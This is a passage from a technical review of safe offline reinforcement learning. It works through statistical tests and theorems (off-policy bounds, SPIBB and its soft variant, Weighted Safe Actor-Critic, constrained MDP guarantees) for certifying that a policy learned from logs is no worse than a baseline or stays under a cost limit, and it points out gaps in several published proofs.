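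The remedy is again to bound how far the cost falls below its maximum M. The fixed-limit test then needs a lower bound on the mean of w(M − C), which is never negative and has its long tail on the high side, where it is harmless for a lower bound. The relative test averages (w − 1)(C − M), which cannot exceed M. This form also works for long runs, where the largest possible weight makes R enormous. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues developed a version of the Bernstein bound for off-policy evaluation that caps extreme values. Capping w(M − C) can only raise the estimated cost, so the certificate remains valid.

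### The baseline's average as a threshold

Satija and colleagues' importance-sampling method, as noted earlier, uses the baseline's average return as its threshold, with no margin for error in that average. For a cost with ζ = 0, the test becomes

mean(wC) + t · s(wC)/√n ≤ average logged cost of the baseline.

Their proof shows that a candidate whose true return is below this average passes with probability at most δ/d for each objective, but it does not account for the gap between the average and the baseline's true return. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses the same kind of rule, adopting a new driving policy when the lower bound on that policy's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance on the same test data.

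The effect depends on which logs supply the baseline's average. Suppose that average comes from a separate baseline log of equal size, the new policy is worse by a negligible amount, and both policies' averages have a standard error of 1. The difference between the averages then has a standard error of √2, or about 1.41. The test passes the new policy if its average is at least 1.645 lower, which is only 1.16 standard errors of the difference, so it wrongly passes the policy about 12% of the time instead of 5%. If the baseline's average comes from a training set one quarter the size of the test set, as in the split that Thomas and colleagues used, the error rate is about 23%.

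If the average comes from the test set itself, the errors in the two averages partly cancel. In large samples the test is then valid whenever the new policy's cost has at least half the variance of the baseline's. This is always true for a yes/no cost when the two rates are equal. However, the margin still covers all the noise in wC, even though most of it has cancelled. In the two-action example the margin is seven times as wide as it should be, so the test needs about 16,100 records instead of 330.

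This test keeps some of the benefit of pairing. For an 80% chance of passing, it needs about 18,500 records, compared with 750 for the paired test and 36,800 for the test against a fixed limit of 0.19.

The reinforcement learning algorithm in the 2017 paper bounds each policy separately. For costs, it requires the upper bound on the new policy's cost to be below the lower bound on the baseline's. Thomas and colleagues divide δ equally among these bounds so that they all hold at once. The test accounts for the error in the baseline's average, but the difference between the two average costs must exceed the sum of both margins, and the two-action example would need about 93,000 records.

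The correct test for a single log is the paired test given earlier. If the baseline's average comes from a separate log of m trajectories with standard deviation s_b, the correct test is

mean(wC) − baseline average + t · √(s(wC)²/n + s_b²/m) ≤ ζ.

| Test of "no worse than the baseline" | Error rate when the costs are equal | Records in the two-action example |
|---|---|---|
| Paired difference, one log | 5% | 330 |
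| Average inserted from the same log | Almost 0 | 16,100 |
| Average inserted from a separate log of equal size | 12% | 16,100 in each log |
| Separate log of equal size, correct margin | 5% | 32,800 in each log |
| Separate bounds for the two policies, one log | Almost 0 | 93,000 |

### Very low fixed limits

For a rare and serious harm with a yes/no cost, the limit may be as low as one run in 1,000. If the true rate is p, the probability of n runs without an event is (1 − p)^n. This equals 0.05 when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound on p after n event-free runs is about 3/n. Certifying that the baseline itself meets a limit of 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 event-free runs. If the logs contain one event, about 4,700 runs are needed.

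Student's t test fails here because, without any events, the average and the standard deviation are both zero, so the upper bound is zero however few runs there are. Suppose the true rate is 0.002, twice the limit, and the logs contain 330 runs. There is a 52% chance that the logs include no events, in which case the t test passes the policy. The Bernstein bound remains valid but requires about 8,600 event-free runs to pass a policy, and Hoeffding's inequality requires 1.5 million.

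Testing a new policy takes still more runs, because the harm may occur mainly in runs that the new policy makes more likely. If no trajectory has a weight above w_max, the new policy's rate of harm is at most w_max times the baseline's, so the upper bound becomes 3w_max/n. For a limit of 0.001, a maximum weight of 1.5 requires about 4,500 runs without harm, and the weight of 59,049 from the earlier insulin example would require about 177 million.

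The relative constraint is even harder to certify if ζ = 0. When the logs contain no events, (w − 1)C is zero on every record, so the logs don't indicate which policy causes less harm. If the new policy makes some runs more likely than the baseline did, the harm might occur only in those runs. No number of event-free runs can rule this out, although a large number does show that both policies have low rates of harm.

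A positive tolerance ζ makes certification possible because the new policy's rate can exceed the baseline's by at most (w_max − 1) times the baseline's rate, where w_max is the maximum weight. With w_max = 1.5, about 1,500 event-free runs are enough for ζ = 0.001.

### Mixtures and several candidates

A safety test can reject a policy but can't repair it. *Conformal Policy Control* counts this as a limitation of Seldonian algorithms, which cannot regulate an existing policy trained by someone else's algorithm. Mixing the rejected policy with the baseline is a partial remedy. At each step, the mixture takes action a with probability

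απ(a|s) + (1 − α)π_b(a|s),

where α is the candidate's share. If the baseline gives an action probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixture gives it between 0.2 and 0.7, whatever the candidate does.

Mixing also makes the weights much less extreme. In the insulin example, ten high doses in a row had a weight of 59,049. With α = 0.1, each of these decisions has a weight of 1.2, and ten in a row have a weight of about 6.

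The 2015 algorithm chooses α by cross-validation. It repeatedly learns a policy from part of the training set and scores the mixture on the rest, then tests only the final mixture on the test set. Thomas and colleagues tried this on Mountain Car, a standard simulated control problem. With the Bernstein-type bound, cross-validation reduced the number of trajectories needed for a safe improvement from 900 to 400.

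Satija and colleagues instead try ten mixtures on the test set, with the baseline's share ranging from 0 to 90%. They return the best one that passes, or the baseline if none does. Each test can pass a bad policy with probability δ, so the chance that at least one bad mixture passes can reach 10δ. Mixtures of the same two policies have similar estimates, so the true error rate is probably much lower, but the certificate does not establish this.

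The simplest correction for testing several candidates is to divide δ by the number of candidates. For ten candidates and an overall δ of 0.05, each test runs at 0.005 and needs about 2.5 times as many records as a single test at 0.05.

The 2017 diabetes simulation used this approach with 27 candidates and no separate training set. A doctor chose a range for two dosing parameters, and each candidate covered a different quarter of that range. Since a candidate's estimate used only the days in its own quarter, six months of logs gave it about 45 days. Setting aside a fifth of the logs for training would have avoided the correction but left only about nine days per candidate for the search.

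Testing the candidates in a fixed order avoids dividing δ among them. *Available Guardrails* (2026) takes this approach in selective prediction, where a model answers only when it is confident enough. The procedure uses separate data to choose a starting threshold, then tests a grid of thresholds from there downward and stops at the first failure. For policies, the analyst could start with the mixture closest to the baseline and increase α until a mixture fails, then return the last one that passed. This procedure can return a bad mixture only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, so testing each mixture at level δ keeps the probability of returning a bad one at or below δ.

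Another option is to choose between the candidate and the baseline once at the start of each run, picking the candidate with probability α. The mixture's cost is then exactly αJ_c(π) + (1 − α)J_c(π_b), so its excess over the baseline is α times the candidate's. A single upper bound U on the candidate's excess therefore covers every mixture. If U = 0.02 and ζ = 0.005, the analyst can set α to 0.25 without another test. With ζ = 0, mixing doesn't help, because the mixture is better than the baseline only if the candidate is. Under a fixed limit, mixing can bring the cost of an over-limit candidate within the limit only if the baseline is below it. Choosing once per run also doesn't remove the extreme weights, so U may be large.

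Repeating the whole procedure raises the same problem of multiple tests. The 2015 paper includes an incremental version that deploys each improved policy, collects new logs and tests again. The paper originally gave 2δ as the upper bound on the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected the bound to kδ, which is 50% for ten rounds with δ = 5%.

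If each round compares the candidate with the latest policy and allows its cost to be up to ζ higher, the cost can rise by as much as kζ over k rounds, even when every test is correct. Using a fixed limit or comparing every candidate with the original baseline prevents this drift.

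## Theorems for doing no worse than the baseline

A held-out test evaluates a policy after the search has finished. Another approach is to restrict the search so that every policy it can return is no worse than the baseline, up to a tolerance. This needs no test set, and trying many policies doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it covers all of them at once. But a guarantee this broad has to allow for the worst case, so the tolerance is large unless there are a great many logs.

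### The performance difference lemma

Most theorems of this kind start from a standard formula for the difference between two policies' costs. Let Q_b(s, a) be the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and following the baseline from then on. Let d_π(s) be the share of its discounted time that the new policy spends in state s. The performance difference lemma is

J_c(π) − J_c(π_b) = (1/(1 − γ)) · Σ_s d_π(s) Σ_a [π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)] Q_b(s, a).

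Suppose that in one state the baseline gives a high dose with probability 0.2 and a low dose otherwise, and Q_b is 12 for the high dose and 10 for the low dose. A new policy that gives the high dose with probability 0.1 changes the inner sum by −0.1 × 12 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.2. If it spends 5% of its time in that state, matches the baseline everywhere else, and γ is 0.99, its total cost is lower than the baseline's by 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1.

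An action that both policies take with the same probability drops out of the sum, even if the logs contain nothing about its cost. The remaining values are the baseline's, and the logs are runs of the baseline, so these values are easier to estimate than the new policy's visits d_π. But d_π is never negative, so if the inner sum is zero or less in every state, the new policy can't cost more than the baseline, whichever states it visits. This condition isn't enough to guarantee a cost below a fixed limit, because that also depends on how high the baseline's cost is.

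### Copying the baseline where records are scarce

Baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB, uses the first of these properties. Laroche and colleagues estimate a model of the environment from the logs, consisting of the average reward and the frequency of each next state for every state-action pair. For any pair with fewer records than a chosen threshold, N_min, the new policy copies the baseline's probability. In each state, the algorithm gives the remaining probability to the action with the best estimated value among those with at least N_min records. It then recalculates the values for the new policy and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The final policy is the best in the estimated model among those that obey the copying rule.

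For example, suppose the baseline takes four actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the logs contain 16, 12, 8 and 4 records of them. With N_min = 10, the last two actions keep their baseline probabilities, and the better of the first two gets 0.7. If only one action had enough records, the policy could not change in this state, because the other three probabilities would determine the fourth.

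The published theorems concern rewards, but they apply to costs with the sign reversed. Let V_max be the largest total cost, in absolute value, that any policy can have. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is no worse than the baseline up to a tolerance of

ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) · √((2/N_min) · ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)) − estimated saving,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The estimated saving is the amount by which the new policy lowers the cost in the model. It is never negative, because the baseline itself obeys the copying rule.

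With 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the logarithm is ln 8,000 + 100 ln 2, or 78.3, and the factor in front of the root is 400V_max. If we ignore the estimated saving and want a tolerance of a tenth of V_max, the root must be 0.00025. N_min is then 156.6/0.00025², or about 2.5 billion records for every state-action pair whose probability changes. With the same number of records, we could establish that the new policy is no worse than the baseline (ζ = 0) if the estimated saving were a tenth of V_max.

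The requirement of 2.5 billion is mostly due to the long horizon, and it falls to 25 million with γ = 0.9. The term 2^|S| appears because the error bound covers every possible set of next states. Removing this term would reduce the 2.5 billion by a factor of about 9.

The theorem still improves on an older one that Laroche and colleagues generalize. The older theorem guarantees a nearly optimal policy only if every pair has enough records, which in the example means about 626 million for each of the 400 pairs. Under baseline bootstrapping, N_min is a setting of the algorithm, so an analyst can make a certified change in one state even if only two of its actions have enough records.

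Laroche and colleagues also tried a looser rule, which lets the new policy take a rarely recorded action less often than the baseline but not more often. It did better in most of their experiments, but their proof of safety doesn't cover it.

Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Safe Policy Improvement*, adapt SPIBB to large problems. Their algorithm MCTS-SPIBB uses Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating possible futures, and they prove that its policy converges to the SPIBB policy as the number of simulations increases. The search makes the policy easier to compute, but because it converges to the same policy, it doesn't reduce the number of records that the bound requires. They also introduce SDP-SPIBB, which uses a more scalable form of dynamic programming.

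### Protecting several objectives at once

The copying rule either fixes an action's probability or leaves it free. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* replaces it with a limit on the weighted deviation from the baseline in each state:

Σ_a e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε.

Here e(s, a) is an error bound that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records. With the bound from the 100-state example, e is about 0.40 for an action with 1,000 records and 4.0 for one with 10. If ε = 0.1, the new policy can move about 0.13 of probability between two actions with 1,000 records each, but only about 0.02 if one of them has 10 records.

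Satija and colleagues extend this to several rewards and costs. In each state, their method solves a linear program, which means finding the best value of a linear function under linear constraints:

maximize Σ_a π(a|s) Q_λ(s, a), subject to

- Σ_a e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε,
- Σ_a π(a|s) A_k(s, a) ≥ 0 for every reward k,
- Σ_a π(a|s) A_k(s, a) ≤ 0 for every cost k.

The probabilities must also be non-negative and sum to 1. Q_λ combines the estimated values of all the objectives with user-chosen weights λ, counting costs as negative. The advantage A_k(s, a) is the difference in value between taking action a once in state s before following the baseline and following the baseline from the start. The method updates Q_λ as the policy improves, but always measures the advantages relative to the baseline.

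Consider a state in which the baseline uses three actions:

| Action | Baseline probability | Reward advantage | Cost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | +4 | +3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −1 | −2 |

If the user weights only the reward, the unconstrained choice is always action 2, which raises the reward by 4 but also the cost by 3. With the cost constraint and no limit on deviation, the best choice is action 2 with probability 0.4 and action 3 with probability 0.6. The reward gain is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1, and the change in cost is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0. If each action has 1,000 records and ε is 0.1, the limit on deviation permits about a quarter of this move, for a gain of about 0.25.

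The performance difference lemma shows why the constraints protect every objective. The baseline's own average advantage is zero in every state, so the lemma's inner sum equals Σ_a π(a|s) A_k(s, a). The program keeps this sum at or below zero for each cost in every state, so the total cost in the model can't exceed the baseline's. The same argument applies to each reward with the sign reversed. (Satija and colleagues print the lemma without the factor 1/(1 − γ), but only the sign matters here.)

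A single constraint on the weighted sum of the objectives would not give this protection. With equal weights, always taking action 2 has a net benefit of 4 − 3 = 1, so it would pass even though it adds 3 to the cost.

The program always has a solution, whatever the data and however small ε is, because setting π = π_b makes the deviation and every objective's average advantage zero. A program with a fixed limit in place of the advantage constraints could have no solution.

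### No loss in any state

Requiring no loss in each state is stricter than requiring no loss in total. Suppose a policy spends 10% of its time in states where it adds 1 to the lemma's inner sum and 90% in states where it subtracts 1. With γ = 0.99, its total cost is 80 lower than the baseline's, but the advantage constraints rule it out. To allow such trade-offs, an analyst would need to know how often the new policy visits each state, but the logs directly show only how often the baseline does.

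The constraints can also rule out changes that work only in combination, because an action's advantage is calculated as if the baseline chose every later action. Suppose a stronger drug is safe only if a doctor checks the patient the next day, and the baseline rarely includes this check. The drug then has a bad cost advantage, so the constraints exclude it, even if a policy that combined the drug with the check would be better in every state.

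In their proof, Satija and colleagues treat the per-state condition as equivalent to no loss in total. The per-state condition is stronger, but the program imposes it, so this error does not affect the result.

### What the tolerance amounts to

The advantage constraints are exact only in the estimated model. For the real environment, Satija and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every objective is no worse than the baseline up to

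ζ = ε · V_max/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the tolerance is 10V_max. The values of two policies can differ by at most 2V_max, so this guarantee rules out nothing. It rules out some outcomes only when ε is below 0.02, and a tolerance of 0.1V_max requires ε = 0.001. In the earlier three-action example, that ε would reduce the permitted move from about 25% to about 0.25%.

Satija and colleagues ran their simulations with γ = 0.99 and ε set to 0.01, 0.1 or 1, which gives tolerances of V_max, 10V_max and 100V_max. The bound would have allowed far worse results, so any low failure rates in those simulations are evidence of how the method behaves on those problems but don't confirm the bound.

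### The gap in the soft variant's proof

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* that the soft variant's proof of safety fails. The original single-objective algorithms don't include advantage constraints, so the proof assumes instead that uncertainty doesn't grow too fast from one step to the next. The expected error bound at the next state-action pair must be at most κ times the current one, for some κ below 1/γ.

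This assumption fails in a simple environment. The first state has one action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. If the logs contain 100 visits to the first state and n = 2, each final state has about 50. Error bounds shrink with the square root of the count, so the bound at a final state is about √2, or 1.41, times the bound at the first state. For γ = 0.99, the assumption requires this ratio to be below 1.01. Setting n = 2 breaks the assumption whenever γ exceeds about 0.71, and a larger n breaks it for any smaller γ. Scholl and colleagues also searched a benchmark of random environments. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and dataset that met the assumption for every pair.

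Another theorem in the 2019 paper avoids this assumption by requiring the new policy to be advantageous, meaning that its average advantage over the baseline, in reward terms, is at least zero in every state. The original algorithms meet this condition only if they stop after one round of improvement, because in later rounds they compare actions by the new policy's values instead of the baseline's.

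Even this theorem needed repair, because its proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to values of Q_b calculated from the estimated model. The inequality requires averages of independent observations, and those values aren't such averages. Scholl and colleagues instead estimate Q_b(s, a) by averaging the logged returns that followed each visit to (s, a), and require the new policy to be advantageous according to that estimate.

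The proof splits the true Q_b in the lemma into this estimate and its error. The estimate contributes no loss, because the policy is advantageous. The error contributes at most εG_max in each state, where G_max is the largest possible return in absolute value, because the policy obeys the limit on weighted deviation. Adding up these errors over time gives a tolerance of εG_max/(1 − γ). The logged returns for each state-action pair must be independent, so an analyst can't simply count every visit within one trajectory, because the returns from those visits share later rewards.

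The multi-objective method only partly supplies the missing condition. Its advantage constraints apply in every round and to every objective, so it doesn't need the assumption that Scholl and colleagues refuted. However, it calculates the advantages from the estimated model, and its proof cites the 2019 theorem with the faulty use of Hoeffding's inequality. Using averages of logged returns for each objective instead seems to be a straightforward repair. The program's constraints would still be linear, and the baseline would still satisfy them. The error bound would have to cover all d objectives, which would add only ln d to the logarithm in the bound.

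The repair also allows a smaller error bound, because the bound no longer has to cover every possible set of next states. The table gives the number of records each of two actions would need before a policy could move all its probability from one to the other. The numbers are for 100 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.1 and a tolerance of a tenth of the maximum value.

| Rule | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
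| Copying rule | 2.5 billion | 25 million |
| Soft limit with the model's error bound | 626 million | 6.3 million |
| Soft limit with logged returns | 72 million | 720,000 |

The middle row depends on the faulty proof. In the last row, each record is an independent return.

### How much data the bounds need in practice

Scholl and colleagues tested the bounds on Wet Chicken, a simulated problem in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall without going over. It has only 25 states and 5 actions. With γ = 0.95, returns lie between 0 and 80. The baseline scores 29.5, the best policy 43.1 and a policy that chooses actions at random 20.7.

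They set ε to 0.01. Since only differences between policies matter, they could shift the returns to lie between −40 and 40, which makes G_max 40 and the tolerance 0.01 × 40/0.05 = 8. The new policy's guaranteed score is therefore at least 21.5, which is barely better than random. The next table gives the repaired method's average score in the worst 1% of 10,000 runs, with Hoeffding's inequality and with a Bernstein-type bound that uses the variance of the returns.

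| Logged steps | Hoeffding | Bernstein-type |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 |

The guarantee held in every run, and even the worst runs scored far above 21.5, so the bound is very loose. Halving ε tightens the bound by raising the guaranteed score to 25.5, but with a million steps it lowers the two worst-case scores to 30.9 and 33.2. Using a much smaller failure probability, δ = 0.001, lowers them less, to 31.9 and 34.9.

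They left the copying rule out of this test because it would almost never have changed the baseline. They calculated that the same tolerance requires N_min = 1,832,114 for δ = 0.05, but that number corresponds to δ = 0.95. The correct number for δ = 0.05 is about 2.07 million.

A third method, DUIPI, approximates the variance of each action's estimated value and bounds the new policy's score without reference to the baseline. With a million steps, its bound was 37.6, and its average score in the worst 1% of runs was 38.0. The bound is much more informative than 21.5, but it ignores correlations between estimates and assumes that the values follow a normal distribution. If those approximations are poor, the true failure rate could be higher than stated.

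When Scholl and colleagues tuned the methods for performance alone, they chose settings at which the theorems guarantee nothing. On a benchmark with 50 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, they used N_min = 10 for the copying rule. At δ = 0.05, its bound is about 236V_max before subtracting the estimated saving. For the soft variant they used ε = 2, which gives a tolerance of 40V_max. In practice, these methods work as cautious learning rules, and an analyst would normally still need a held-out test to certify their output.

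### Large state spaces

Counting records works only when there are few states. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved a baseline-relative theorem for large or continuous state spaces, where an algorithm has to estimate values with a general function such as a neural network. In their method, Weighted Safe Actor-Critic, an actor selects the policy and two critics estimate its reward and cost.

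The actor maximizes the estimated reward minus a penalty. The penalty is λ times the amount by which the estimated cost exceeds that of a reference policy, which can be the baseline, or zero if there is no excess. Each critic fits a value function that roughly satisfies the Bellman equation on the logs. For costs, this equation requires the value of an action to equal its immediate cost plus γ times the value of what follows. Many functions may roughly satisfy the equation, especially where data are scarce. The reward critic's training objective favors those that give the new policy the lowest estimated reward relative to the baseline, and the cost critic's objective favors those that give it the highest estimated cost.

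The theorem uses normalized costs, J̄_c = (1 − γ)J_c, which lie between −1 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out a term that shrinks faster,

J̄_c(π) − J̄_c(π_b) ≤ O(V_max · C · √(ln(|F||Π||W|/δ)/N) + C√ε_1) + ε_opt + V_max/λ.

N is the total number of records, and V_max here equals 1/(1 − γ). F, Π and W are the sets of value functions, policies and weights that the algorithm considers, and C bounds the root-mean-square size of the weights. ε_1 measures how poorly the functions in F can represent the true values, and ε_opt is the error left by the actor's optimization. The bound on the loss of reward has the same form without the last term.

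The last term appears because the actor may increase cost to gain reward. An excess cost of x adds λx to the penalty, and the reward can't rise by more than V_max, so the excess can improve the objective only if x is at most V_max/λ. With γ = 0.99, keeping this term to 0.01 requires λ = 10,000. A λ this large is likely to make optimization harder, which increases ε_opt unless the actor runs for more rounds.

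Wei and colleagues need the logs to cover only the reference policy. The performance difference lemma has a second form that helps to explain why:

J_c(π) − J_c(π_b) = (1/(1 − γ)) · Σ_s d_b(s) Σ_a [π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)] Q_π(s, a).

This form uses the baseline's visits d_b and the new policy's values Q_π, whereas SPIBB uses the new policy's visits and the baseline's values. The logs show the baseline's visits directly. They may contain little about Q_π, but the critics then use worst-case values, so the actor's objective doesn't favor actions that the logs don't cover. The baseline's weight relative to its own logs is 1 on every record, so the logs always cover it.

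By contrast, the usual methods for fixed limits adjust λ during training and need accurate cost estimates for every policy they pass through. Theorems for these methods therefore assume that the logs cover all policies. Wei and colleagues conjecture that such methods cannot avoid this assumption.

Their own theorem still makes strong assumptions. The records must be independent draws from the baseline's distribution of states and actions, but consecutive steps of a trajectory depend on one another. An analyst also can't check from the logs whether F contains a good approximation to the reward and cost values of every candidate policy, as the theorem requires, including policies that the logs barely cover.

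The statistical error shrinks as 1/√N. As a rough illustration, suppose F and Π each contain a million functions, W contains only the constant weight 1, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.1, and the constant hidden in the O-notation is 1. Then about 30 million records in total would reduce the statistical error to 0.1. That is far fewer than 2.5 billion for every changed pair. But the hidden constant, ε_1 and ε_opt are all unknown, so the theorem shows how the guarantee improves with more data but doesn't give a number that an analyst could use as a certificate.

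The algorithm as printed also seems to have a problem with reference policies that randomize, because it penalizes each action separately. Suppose a reference policy chooses two actions equally often, one with reward 0 and cost 0 and the other with reward 1 and cost 1. Its average reward and cost are both 0.5. With λ = 10, the penalty on the second action is 10 × 0.5 = 5, so the actor always chooses the first. This lowers the cost, but it also lowers the reward by 0.5 however much data there is, which contradicts the reward half of the theorem. Penalizing the policy's average cost in each state would avoid the problem, because the reference policy would then incur no penalty.

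Wei and colleagues say that theirs is the first work in safe offline learning to prove that a policy can improve on the baseline in both reward and safety. If they mean the property itself, they overlook a 2021 result. Satija and colleagues stated a high-probability guarantee for every reward and cost at once in environments with finitely many states, which Wei and colleagues don't mention in their related-work discussion. The 2021 proof has the gap described above, but the same paper also adapts the held-out test to several objectives, and that version doesn't depend on SPIBB.

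The 1/√N rate isn't entirely new either. In the finite setting, the error bounds e(s, a) shrink with the square root of the number of records, so an analyst can reduce ε at the same rate without restricting the policy any further, and the tolerance shrinks with it. Wei and colleagues extend this kind of guarantee to general value functions and to any reference policy that the logs cover.

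## Theorems for staying under a fixed limit

Baseline-relative theorems rely on the baseline always meeting its own constraint and its logs always covering it. Under a fixed limit, the baseline's cost may exceed the limit, and the logs may contain little about lower-cost policies. Theorems for fixed limits therefore have to assume that some policy meets the limit and that the logs cover that policy.

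### Room below the limit

An early guarantee of this kind for offline learning came from Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*. They treat the limit as a known constant, though in their own experiments they set it at about 75% of an existing policy's cost. They also assume Slater's condition, as most later theorems do. It requires a policy π and a margin φ > 0 such that

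J_c(π) ≤ L − φ.

In the two-action example, action 1 causes harm with probability 0.2 and action 2 with probability 0.1. The lowest possible cost is 0.1, from always taking action 2. No policy meets a limit of 0.09. Only that policy meets a limit of 0.1, and its cost equals the limit, so Slater's condition fails. With a limit of 0.11, the condition holds with φ = 0.01.

The margin φ leaves room for estimation error. If cost estimates can be wrong by κ, an algorithm can aim for L − κ to keep the true cost at or below L. Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022) use this method in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* and show that it lowers the reward by an amount proportional to κ/φ. Suppose L = 10, the best allowed policy costs exactly 10, a safer one costs 8, and κ = 0.5. Running the safer policy a quarter of the time lowers the average cost to 9.5 and gives up a quarter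 of the difference in reward between the two policies. If the safer policy cost 9.5, it would have to run every time.

Methods that penalize cost also use the margin φ to bound the penalty λ. Ko, Tewari and Hong show in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) that λ never has to exceed 1/φ if normalized rewards lie between 0 and 1. At the optimal λ, no policy scores higher than the best allowed policy on reward minus λ times the excess over the limit. On this score, the strictly safe policy gains at least λφ from being under the limit and loses at most 1 in reward, so λφ can't be more than 1.

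Chen and colleagues prove that without Slater's condition no offline algorithm can guarantee zero violation. For example, suppose the limit is 0.19, one action costs exactly 0.19, and the other costs slightly more. If the difference is small enough, an algorithm can't determine from the logs which action costs more, and if it must return a policy, it will often choose the action that exceeds the limit. A Seldonian procedure avoids the violation by returning "no solution found".

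Le and colleagues suggest raising the limit by a tiny amount if Slater's condition fails. This satisfies the condition, but the guarantee then applies to the higher limit, and a tiny φ allows a very large λ.

Under the baseline-relative constraint, the baseline is a strictly safe policy with margin φ = ζ whenever ζ is positive, and the analyst knows both the policy and the margin without any data. At ζ = 0, the baseline has no margin. A policy with lower cost may still have one. In the two-action example, always taking action 2 costs 0.09 less than the baseline. But the analyst has to learn this from the logs, and if the baseline already took action 2 every time, no policy would have a margin.

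A guarantee of staying under the limit can depend on whether the analyst knows a strictly safe policy or only knows that one exists. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) studies learners that act in the real environment while they learn. According to the paper, it may be impossible to guarantee zero violation with high probability without prior knowledge of a strictly safe policy.

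### A guarantee that needs full coverage

Le and colleagues minimize a main cost, such as travel time, while keeping other costs within limits. Their algorithm estimates costs by K rounds of regression on the logs and penalizes the limited costs by a multiple of at most B. It stops when its estimated distance from the best trade-off falls below ω. For a single limit, the returned policy satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

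J_c(π̂) ≤ L + 2(V + ω)/B + (√γ/(1 − γ)^(3/2)) · (√β · ε + 2γ^(K/2) · V/√(1 − γ)).

V is the largest main cost of a step plus B times c_max, the largest limited cost of a step. Reaching a regression error of ε takes on the order of V⁴/ε² records. β measures coverage. The policy therefore meets the limit only up to several error terms.

Le and colleagues conclude that these terms become small when B and K are large and ε is small. The printed bound doesn't support this for B. V contains B · c_max, so 2V/B is at least 2c_max, however large B is. In one of their simulations, the cost is 1 if the agent steps into a hole and 0 otherwise, and the limit is 0.1. The bound is then at least 2.1, although no policy can cost more than 1.

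The flaw looks fixable, because the argument that bounds the excess cost in Weighted Safe Actor-Critic also applies here. Apart from estimation errors, the excess is then at most (R + ω)/B, where R is the full range of the main cost, and this bound does shrink as B grows.

The coverage term would remain. With γ = 0.99 and costs of at most 1 per step, total costs lie between 0 and 100, and the factor in front of √β · ε is about 995. For the term to be at most 1, ε must be about 0.001 or smaller, even when β is 1, its lowest possible value. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that requires about 15 billion records when B = 10, and the number grows in proportion to β.

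Le and colleagues define β using every possible sequence of policies, including those that switch at each step. For each number of steps, they divide how often a state-action pair can occur after that many steps by how often it occurs in the logs, and take the largest ratio. β is a weighted average of these largest ratios. If every state has an action that the baseline takes at most 10% of the time, β is at least 10, because some policy always takes that action.

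Le and colleagues state that β is finite whenever the environment has finitely many states. This is true only if the baseline gives every reachable state-action pair a positive probability. A baseline that never prescribes more than 8 units of insulin makes β infinite if 10 units is a possible action, even if the final policy never prescribes that dose. The analyst can remove untried doses from the set of actions, but rarely visited states can still make β very large. They mention a "combination lock", in which the agent advances only by choosing the right action at every step. If a lock has 20 steps with two actions each, a baseline that chooses at random completes it about once in a million attempts.

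The analyst also can't measure β reliably. Le and colleagues give a sufficient condition: β is at most L_s · M if the baseline takes every action with probability above 1/M, and no policy can make a state more than L_s times as common as it is in the logs. Anyone who knows π_b can check M, but L_s depends on which states untried policies would reach. Satija and colleagues object to the coefficient for this practical reason. Wei and colleagues add that full coverage is impossible in safety problems because it would require data on every dangerous state and action. Their claim is fair for hospitals and roads but too strong for settings where harms are common and mild.

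Le and colleagues also require that applying one exact round of the calculation to any function in the regression class gives another function in the class (Bellman completeness). They acknowledge that it is generally impossible to estimate how far a class falls short of this. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Li and Tewari, 2023) replaces completeness with the weaker requirement that the class contain the true values, but it still needs coverage of all policies.

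### Covering one good policy

Wei and colleagues conjectured that methods that adjust λ during training need full coverage. However, Chen and colleagues had already avoided this requirement in 2022 for finitely many states. Wei and colleagues may have confused Chen and colleagues' paper with one by Le and colleagues, since they credit Le and colleagues with a method for finite state spaces that uses "deviation control", which is Chen and colleagues' technique.

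The method searches for weights on the logged state-action pairs instead of estimating the cost of every policy it passes through. A pair's weight is the share of discounted time that a policy would spend on it, divided by its share of the logs. The weighted average of the logged costs estimates the policy's normalized cost. The weights must also make the time spent in each state match the time implied by the starting states and the transitions from other states.

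The search considers only weights up to a ceiling C*, which excludes policies that the logs cover poorly. The logs therefore need to cover only one optimal policy, that is, one with the highest reward among those that meet the limit. With C* = 10, a pair on which that policy spends 5% of its time must make up at least 0.5% of the logs.

With enough records, the returned policy meets the limit exactly, with high probability, and its reward is within about ε of the best allowed. For one limit and more than one action per state, the number of records is on the order of

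(|S| + 1) · C*/((1 − γ)⁴ε²).

The term |S| + 1 appears because there is an optimal policy that randomizes in at most one state. Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which is the same formula with (1 − γ)³ in place of (1 − γ)⁴. No algorithm can reach the same accuracy in every such problem with fewer records than this bound.

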